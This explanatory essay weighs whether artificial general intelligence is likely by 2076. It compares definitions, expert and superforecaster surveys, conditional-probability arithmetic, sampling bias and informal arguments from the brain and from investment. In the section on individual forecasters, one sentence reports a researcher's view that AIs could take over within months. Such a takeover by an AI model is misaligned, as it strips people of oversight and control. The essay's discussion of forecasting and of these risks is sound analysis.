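# Is artificial general intelligence likely within fifty years? The evidence and the informal reasons for believing it

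## What does it mean to say that AGI is likely within fifty years?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, rather than one job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Many researchers, forecasters and interested outsiders think AGI will more likely than not arrive within fifty years. The terms of this claim are hard to define, especially "AGI".

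*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of AGI, and notes that many of the proposed definitions come from companies selling the models, which tie the definition to what their own products do. The resulting disputes are often about definitions rather than facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a leading model. People largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. Much the same happened in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. If they are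 right under some loose definition, the fifty-year question is already settled for that definition but may still be open for a stricter one.

### Four definitions

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that this is a high bar because it includes every task, not only the intellectual ones. A machine that can draft a contract but cannot wire a house would not count as HLMI.

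Other respondents in the same surveys answered a second question, about full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), this question follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, so FAOL plainly includes physical work. Since jobs consist of tasks, a world with HLMI ought to have FAOL already or be close to it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, called the two questions "logically similar". Yet respondents' estimates for HLMI and FAOL have been more than sixty years apart in every round, and in the 2023 survey the fifty-year limit falls between them.

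The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more exact definition. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

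Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the looser definitions in a January 2020 talk to a student club at Stanford, published as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. When asked what AGI meant, he said it was a thing that can do "all the kind of smart stuff that humans do".

| Definition | Physical work | Price | Standard of comparison | Feasible, on sale or in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
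| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Human workers, on every task | Feasible |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Human workers, in every occupation | Feasible: machines "could be built" |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Left out | At most five times the human cost | 90th-percentile professional of 2025, on 90% of tasks | On sale |
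| Shlegeris | Left out, by implication | None set | Humans in general | Exists |

Forecasters use "HLMI" in different senses, so forecasts of "HLMI by 2040" could concern different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term, but for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of physical tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that an older survey used it for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

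Definitions of AGI proper more often leave out physical work than include it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues, based on a study of nine earlier definitions, in which physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. This matters a lot if robots lag behind software. If AI could do every desk job well but no machine could fit a kitchen, we would have AGI by the panel's definition but not HLMI.

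A definition of AGI as "human-level" AI also has to specify which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools, and concludes that the phrase cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That is a fair objection to using the term mathematically, but a forecast needs only a conventional choice, such as the one LEAP makes. LEAP also fixes the professional's performance as of 2025, so the target doesn't move as professionals get better with AI's help.

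Shlegeris pointed out the main weakness of the loose definition, which is that it sets no limit on price. Shlegeris thought AGI would hardly change the world if it cost $500,000 to do an hour's worth of human intellectual work, but that at $100, roughly what a well-trained knowledge worker costs in a rich country, "life gets pretty interesting". Compared with that worker, a system would have to cost less than $100 an hour to meet the HLMI definition, but could cost up to $500 under LEAP's. Shlegeris suggested imagining a system that costs $10,000 an hour at first and halves in price every eighteen months. Its price would take between six and seven halvings, or about ten years, to fall to $100. A forecaster who ignores price could therefore predict AGI a decade earlier than one who considers it, which is a serious error in a five-year forecast but a tolerable one in a fifty-year forecast.

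None of the four definitions requires the machines to be widely used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues wrongly describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, since the survey's own wording excludes adoption from the definition.

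A machine that met the HLMI standard would certainly be able to do all the intellectual work humans do, and once it was on sale it would also meet the panel's definition, or very nearly. Anyone who thinks HLMI likely by a certain date should therefore think AGI in the intellectual sense at least as likely by then. Doubts about robots are reasons to think HLMI less likely, but they have little bearing on AGI in the intellectual sense.

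### "Likely"

In this claim, "likely" means a probability above 50%. On a scale that AI Impacts offered its respondents, "likely" starts at 61%, and 41–60% is "about even chance". Someone who puts the probability of AGI within fifty years at 55% therefore believes the claim as defined here, even though that scale would not call it "likely".

A probability of this kind is subjective. It expresses how confident a person is, since nobody can rerun the century a hundred times and count how often AGI arrives. Someone at 60% should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives in time. Many predictions made at 60% confidence can be checked together, because about six in ten should come true, but a single forecast about AGI can't be checked this way. A person's number can also change from day to day, as Shlegeris implied by introducing a figure for the next fifty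 years with the words "today, I'm feeling".

Surveys usually report a median year, the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Fifty years from December 2026 run to the end of 2076, so a person whose median year is 2076 or earlier thinks AGI is at least as likely as not within that period. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the others for its probability within set periods, usually ten, twenty and fifty years. To get a median year for the group, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a group's median year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

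Many forecasts are also conditional, which means they hold only if something else is true. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question did not.

Suppose a forecaster, on that assumption, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2055 and 90% by 2110. The median year is 2055, and a straight line between the last two points puts the chance by the end of 2076 at about 65%. To drop the assumption, the forecaster has to say how likely a disruption is. With a 15% chance of one, and a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2076 regardless, the overall figure is

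0.85 × 65% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 58%.

AGI is still likely. If the forecaster had put the chance of disruption at 40%, the overall probability of AGI would have been 47%, and they would think AGI likely if science continues undisturbed but unlikely overall.

Conditions like these are easy to lose when people repeat a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a company could do better with automated AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. LEAP's years for AGI are likewise conditional on its arrival before 2100.

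### Why fifty years?

The fifty-year limit comes from planning, not from anything about the technology that makes 2076 special. When explaining to the students why a person might work on AI safety, Shlegeris observed that research can hardly be aimed at a single event more than half a century away. Most of the ways Shlegeris's own work might do good would fail if AGI were that distant. If AGI could not come within fifty years, Shlegeris said, "I should probably really rethink my life plans".

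In the talk, Shlegeris also called AGI a "big deal", meaning that there is little point in making concrete plans for the time after it, much as a five-year plan is pointless for someone who knows that aliens will invade next year. On this view, AGI within the limit is a reason both to do certain work now and to keep plans for the time after it tentative.

The argument supports setting some limit better than it supports setting it at fifty years. Shlegeris could not name a clear case of anyone usefully solving a technical problem even twenty years before the solution was needed. His only candidate was encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and he doubted that foresight had motivated its inventors. If research can usefully be done only twenty years ahead, the limit should be shorter. A government planning power stations or a student choosing a career might choose a different limit.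 The end date also depends on when the question is asked, and fifty years from the talk is 2070. Still, fifty years is about the length of a working life, and AI Impacts also used it as the furthest horizon in its questions about jobs.

### Possible, eventual, and by 2076

People who argue about AGI often switch between asking whether it is possible, whether it will ever arrive, and whether it will arrive by 2076. If it arrives by 2076, the answer to all three questions is yes, but AGI could also be possible and never arrive, or arrive only after 2076. *Pathways to AGI* describes a wide range of views. Some commentators deny that AGI can ever be reached, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a kind of AGI may already be here.

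An argument can provide strong evidence on one of these points and almost none on the next. The fact that human brains produce general intelligence is a strong reason to think some physical system can, but we can't infer a date from it. Shlegeris said that whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, is "almost surely technically feasible" but not going to happen within twenty years. A good argument that today's methods will stall counts far more against AGI within ten years than against AGI within fifty, since researchers would have more time to find other methods.

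Survey questions can also blur the distinction between AGI arriving later and never arriving. If a survey asks how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 90% chance of existing, a respondent who thinks there is a 15% chance it never comes cannot accurately answer with any number. LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but the other 20% includes both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never does.

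### Why someone believes it, and whether it is true

When a person says that AGI is likely by 2076, we can ask what caused them to believe it, what reasons they give for it, and what evidence bears on whether it is true.

The cause of a person's belief is something that happened in their life, such as reading an essay at school, joining a circle of friends, taking a job, or spending an evening with a startling new model. Shlegeris, for example, came across arguments about the danger of AI at fifteen while "browsing the internet", found them compelling, and says that this was the extent of Shlegeris's understanding until a few years before the talk. The stated reasons are whatever the person offers when asked. AI Impacts collected them with an optional box asking which considerations had been important, and the answers may or may not describe what persuaded people. Evidence consists of facts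 that make AGI by 2076 more or less probable regardless of who knows them, such as how fast the abilities of AI systems are growing.

The three can coincide, as when someone studies a trend, is convinced by it and cites it. They can also differ. A student might pick up the belief from admired friends, then defend it with a trend looked up afterwards, and that trend may still be good evidence. Shlegeris advised writing out every step of an argument and marking the steps one believes because other people "seem smart, and they seem to think this". Those people's opinion is then a cause of the belief, and whether it is also evidence depends on what they know about the subject and how they came to their own view.

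## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

Most surveys of AI researchers and forecasters put the median year for AGI, or something close to it, before 2076. The main exception is full automation of labour, which researchers expect decades later. A survey's result depends on who answered, what exactly was asked and how the analysts combined the answers, and any of these can move a group's estimate from one side of 50% to the other.

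### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent large survey of when experts expect AGI is the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. At least 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) took part. The institute asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, and the year at 2047.

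Neither answer is a probability for 2076, but together they give one. The experts' years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so we have to multiply them by the 80%. The end of 2076 comes after 2065, so the chance that AGI has arrived by then, given that it arrives this century, is somewhere between 75% and 100%. The overall chance therefore lies between

0.80 × 75% = 60% and 0.80 × 100% = 80%.

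For a single figure, we can draw a straight line from 75% in 2065 to 100% in 2100. By 2076, eleven of those thirty-five years have passed, which gives 75% + (11/35 × 25%) ≈ 83%, and

0.80 × 83% ≈ 66%.

This estimate is probably a little low. The experts assigned 25 percentage points to the fifteen years up to 2065, and the straight line spreads the next 25 points evenly over thirty-five years, which implies that the yearly chance of AGI drops abruptly by more than half in 2065. If the yearly chance declines gradually instead, more of those 25 points fall before 2076. For example, a curve on which the remaining probability keeps shrinking at the rate it did between 2050 and 2065, scaled to reach zero in 2100, gives about 70%.

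The same arithmetic puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 at 20% and their median year at about 2057. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Anyone who reports that experts expect AGI "by 2050" has left out the condition.

These calculations treat the panel as one person who gave all the median answers, though perhaps no member did. Suppose a panel has three members. Ann gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 95% chance of arriving by 2076. Ben's answers are 80% and 50%, and Carla's are 95% and 85%. The median answers, 80% and 85%, multiply to 68%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives about 48% for Ann, 40% for Ben and 81% for Carla, so two of the three think AGI by 2076 is less likely than not.

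The problem disappears if the panellists who are surest of AGI this century also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle of both rankings. That is probably roughly true, since most reasons for expecting AGI soon are also reasons for expecting it at all. The Institute could check by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

Another complication is that the question concerns the panel's future verdict rather than AGI itself. The Institute words some questions this way so that it can score the forecasts later. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed how this can change an answer, using an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress up to 2030 would be "rapid". A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly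 announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. That forecaster should give a 36% probability that the panel will say "rapid".

For AGI the distortion is probably in the other direction, because the starting figure is high. A panellist with the same opinion of the panel who answers 80% must privately believe about 86%. The 80% would be an overstatement only if the panellist had a much lower opinion of the panel. For example, someone who thought the panel would certainly recognise AGI, but would also announce it half the time if it didn't exist, could answer 80% while believing 60%. The chance by 2076 would then be almost exactly 50%.

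Many panellists may not have reasoned this way. One superforecaster admitted misreading the earlier question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability instead. If they did the same with the AGI question, the 80% reflects how likely they themselves think AGI is.

The panel's answers are also seven months old. In the same wave, the experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluation organisation METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts and superforecasters mostly expected slower progress over the past eighteen months than happened. If the panel answered again today, it would probably give earlier dates.

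### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may know little about how AI systems work. AI Impacts surveys only people who have published at leading AI venues. Its latest survey went out in 2024 and drew 1,580 responses. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". Analysts have studied the previous round more closely.

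That round took place in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered. Grace and colleagues report that, if science continues undisrupted, the respondents together gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. In the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, the 50% dates were 13 years later for HLMI (2060) and 48 years later for FAOL (2164).

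Before that, the HLMI date had hardly changed. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 gave 2061, and a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and others found 2060. Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wait had still shortened, from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. By 2023 it was 24 years. The sudden drop came in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that many researchers were reacting to what they had seen. That is reasonable if the new systems surprised them, but it also means that the group's date can move by more than a decade in response to a single year's events.

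An older poll gave earlier dates than any of these except the 2023 HLMI figure. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a looser version of HLMI, a machine that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. On its face this is the strongest survey support for AGI within fifty years, since the LEAP experts' figure for almost the same date is about 66%. Some of the difference must come from the definition, because such a machine falls well short of one that beats top professionals at nearly everything.

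| Survey date | Who answered | Event | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | HLMI, in the looser sense | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | FAOL | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
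| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, without physical work | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |

### How wording changes the answer

Whether respondents to the 2023 survey think AGI is likely within fifty years depends on how the question is worded. They give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance they would give it by 2076 is higher, and probably much higher. They give full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2076. This difference is surprising because HLMI should bring FAOL with it.

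The 69-year gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people, because the survey software assigned the questions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. There were also thousands of respondents, too many for chance to produce a gap that large.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. For it to account for the whole drop from at least 50% to 30% by 2076, researchers would have to think there is at least a 40% chance of a disruption that prevents automation.

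More likely, the answers differ because the two questions bring different kinds of work to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and respondents may think of tasks like those computers already do. Before the FAOL question, they have just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers, and they need to think of only one job that seems out of reach for a century to give a late date. If so, the FAOL answers may reflect more careful thought about what "all" includes. They may also reflect doubts about whether society would let a machine do certain jobs, even though the definition covers only what is feasible. The survey results don't let us separate these two explanations.

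For AGI in the intellectual sense, answers to the FAOL question imply a probability of at least 30% by 2076, and answers to the HLMI question imply more than 50%. The higher minimum is more informative, so on paper the survey supports the fifty-year claim. But people whose answers shift by 69 years when the question changes do not have a settled view of the date, so quoting 2047 alone would be a mistake. Grace acknowledged this problem in 2022 and called the headline figure biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

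The analysts' choices also affect the results, as Adamczewski pointed out. One such choice is how to combine people's answers. If five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2076 at 95%, 90%, 45%, 40% and 35%, the average is 61% but the median is 45%. An analyst who uses the average would report that the group thinks AGI is likely, while one who uses the median would report that the group thinks it is unlikely.

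Averages and medians differ like this when people disagree widely, as AI researchers do. Across the 2023 answers on HLMI and FAOL, about a quarter of respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by about 2045, while at least a quarter put that year beyond 2120. The year 2076 falls well within this range, which is so wide that no single date represents what AI researchers believe.

### A result that is not a forecast

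People who doubt that AGI is near often cite a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the panel's survey, 76% of respondents doubted that AGI would come from scaling up current approaches, which means building larger versions of today's systems with more data and computing power.

This looks like a contradiction of the other surveys, but it answers a different question. It concerns one route to AGI, and it sets no date. A researcher could be sure that larger language models will never be enough and still expect someone to find a better method by 2050. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2076, and gives new methods a 60% chance if scaling fails. The overall chance is

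10% + 0.90 × 60% = 64%.

This person would be among the 76% and would also think AGI likely within fifty years.

The finding counts against forecasts of AGI within a few years, because new methods take time to find, but it counts much less against forecasts of AGI within fifty years. Fifty years ago there were no large language models, and the field has changed its main approach more than once since then. Still, the finding implies that most of these respondents could not reach a high probability of AGI by 2076 simply by extending the current trend.

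### Who answers, and who does not

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In a comment on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader named lilly objected that those who didn't respond might well hold different views, since researchers who aren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. The objection was about the survey's questions on risk, but it applies equally to its questions on dates. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is centuries away may see little point in answering questions about it.

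Because 85% of the people contacted did not respond, a moderate difference between their views and the respondents' could change the result. Suppose the respondents gave HLMI by 2076 an average chance of 65%. If the people who did not respond would have averaged 47%, the average for the whole group would be just under 50%. How far the result can be trusted therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that the two groups are alike.

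AI Impacts gives several such reasons. The organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers from six leading venues, including everyone whose contact details they could find. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants around $50 each so that not only enthusiasts would answer. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Large surveys of specialists often have lower response rates than this one, and a comparable survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%.

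The organisers also looked up details of many people who had not responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the group's forecast earlier, not later as critics suspect.

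The survey may also have overrepresented people who work on AI safety, who tend to expect AGI soon. AI Impacts agrees that they probably responded more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of these people gave the earliest dates in the survey, removing them would move the median only to about the 55th percentile of the original answers.

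Most of this defence was written to protect the survey's findings on risk. The organisers' best argument is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, but that does not bear on dates, for which the evidence is thinner. Still, it seems unlikely that a vague invitation offering payment could attract one kind of forecaster so much more than another that the average differs by eighteen points.

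Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. A high response rate would not remove this bias, because someone who thought at twenty that AI was a dead end probably went into another field and would not be invited to a survey of published AI researchers. People who do not work on AI know less about it, so there is no neutral group of experts to ask instead. The LEAP panel partly addresses this by combining AI scientists, economists and practised forecasters. Its superforecasters have no career invested in AI, yet they gave the same 80% as the experts and a slightly earlier year.

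AI Impacts sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

### AI safety leaders

Groups that study AGI professionally give much earlier dates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as a system able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. Answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, so all 59 accept the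 fifty-year claim by a margin of at least three decades.

Their question resembled the FAOL question and included the same instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption, yet their median year is 83 years earlier than the 2023 survey's. The "more than 90%" threshold is easier to meet because respondents can ignore the jobs that seem hardest to automate. The attendees had also seen two more years of progress.

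But much of the gap must come from who attended. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to devote a career to its dangers, and organisers of a meeting about those dangers have little reason to invite them. Commenters on the published results raised this point, and one added that the attendees came largely from one cluster of like-minded institutions and had been reading each other's memos. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be. The attendees may still be right, since they have spent more time on the question than most AI researchers, many of whom say they have barely considered it.

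Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at the main AI companies and at universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found a similar division. Participants agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they also have more to gain from believing that their work is about to succeed.

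### Individual forecasters

Some of the best-known people in the field now expect AGI before 2030. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to *"It's Soon"*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a fairly high standard. Shane Legg, another founder, puts the chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in November in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is a lower standard, so the two forecasts are for different events.

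Several other forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, including those of many sceptics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

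Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast in the same week. Before METR's estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, had given a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would be possible before 2029. After it, the whole team thought this was likely in 2027. That milestone is narrower than AGI, since a machine could be excellent at AI research but poor at legal work, but the team expects it to speed up later progress.

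Ege Erdil, a researcher who forecasts later dates, still thinks AGI is likely well within the fifty years. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. His median year for full automation was 2040. The dispute between Erdil and Legg therefore matters to anyone planning the next five years, but makes little difference to whether AGI is likely by 2076.

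A forecaster whose median year for AGI is early can still be unsure that it will arrive by 2076. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters best known for expecting superintelligence soon, each gave at least a 10% chance that it would take more than a century or never arrive. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on its arriving by 2027 and another 10% on its arriving after 2195 or never. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. Both have since moved their dates for automated AI research earlier.

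## What reasons do people give without a detailed model?

Few people who answer surveys about AGI have worked out a forecast step by step. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged that many, if not all, of the researchers in earlier surveys had answered more or less off the cuff. Most people who expect AGI rely on arguments short enough to give in conversation. These arguments are often much better support for AGI arriving eventually than for it arriving by 2076.

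In 2022, many AI researchers who expected AGI eventually did not predict it within fifty years. In February and March that year, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all picked at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. According to *Interviews*, the website that presents the results, 75% said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. Only 32% of that group, or 24% of everyone interviewed, put it within fifty years. Another 28% of the group gave a very wide range, so some of them would not have ruled it out. The figures are a poor guide to what researchers think now, because the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT and Gates did not define AGI precisely.

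### The brain and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out two arguments that start from the fact that human intelligence exists. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and the argument from the brain runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
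4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

One argument is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, as the parts of a heart do, and so it could be emulated. The emulation would only need to be close enough to produce roughly the same behaviour. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do the same much faster.

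Many of the well-known objections do little to weaken these arguments. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no ordinary computer could reproduce human thought, because the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that people could then build machines that exploit the same processes. AGI would still be possible, but such machines might take a very long time to develop. The philosopher John Searle argues that an emulated brain might lack a mind, but this doesn't matter if we define AGI by what it can do. The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects how the brain works and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

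The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two, because intelligence may have evolved only through an enormous amount of luck. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so its evolution here tells us little about the difficulty. Engineers do have an advantage over evolution, though, because they can study a working example.

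Neither argument gives a date within fifty years. Chalmers defines "before long" as "within centuries". He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. These estimates are his own judgement and do not follow from the premises. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. We can't infer how long that will take from the fact that brains work.

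The argument from the brain doesn't even show how long the hardware will take. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) combines that argument with the observation that no physical law forbids AGI. It puts the brain's computing power somewhere between 10¹² and 10²⁸ operations per second, and a supercomputer's at 10¹⁸. Computers became fast enough long ago if the low estimate is right, but if the high one is, they would have to become ten billion times faster, which takes about 33 doublings. According to the essay, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to three years, so cheaper chips alone would take between 66 and 100 years to close that gap. AGI may need far less computing power than a brain does, but that depends on the algorithms.

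### Sustained effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found AI safety as a field, argues that the problem of producing general intelligence has a solution because brains have it. He adds that people keep working on the problem and making progress, if slowly. He therefore considers it a good bet, though not a logical necessity, that someone will eventually solve it.

Effort alone would not justify expecting AGI. As Shlegeris remarked in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, people have been trying to summon demons for about 5,000 years, without success. We know that general intelligence exists, but the argument from effort depends on the argument about the brain for that main premise. Alchemy is a closer comparison. Linchuan Zhang points out in a note on the talk's transcript that "we figured out alchemy in the early 1900s", when physicists learned to turn one element into another.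 A medieval prediction that this would eventually happen would have been right, but it would not have helped anyone estimate the date.

Yudkowsky draws the same distinction. He thinks AGI's eventual arrival is one of the few things we can predict about the future, but that almost nobody can time a new invention until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Two years before the first aeroplane flew, and two years before the first nuclear weapon, some people thought the invention was fifty years off. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast we come to understand intelligence, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of understanding. Only the growth of computing power follows a trend we can extend. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used that trend to predict that supercomputers would reach a certain speed by about 2010.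 They reached it in 2008, but the human-level AI he expected at the same time did not arrive.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. It counts for less against the fifty-year claim, because a person can have no idea whether AGI will come in 2031 or 2064 and still be nearly sure it will come before 2076. But not knowing the date doesn't support the claim either. Suppose we were certain AGI would arrive within five hundred years and thought every year equally likely. We would give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2076. To reach 50% on the same assumption, we would have to be certain it would arrive within a century, which is a much stronger belief than that it will arrive eventually.

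### Money and talent

People who want to say when AGI will arrive usually point to how much effort is now going into AI. In a Stanford talk, Gates (2022) observed that AI research was less than a hundred years old, that deep learning (the training of large neural networks, on which today's systems depend) had advanced a lot in about ten years, and that governments, companies and talented people were putting more and more into the field. Gates thought AGI would probably arrive "during our lifetimes", which for a listener of about thirty means within roughly fifty years.

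Investment in AI was already growing by 2016. Karnofsky noted that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million and that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. He quoted a prominent researcher's guess that industry had invested more in the past five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s. He worried that researchers who answered surveys were extrapolating from past progress, and so overlooking how much the field had grown.

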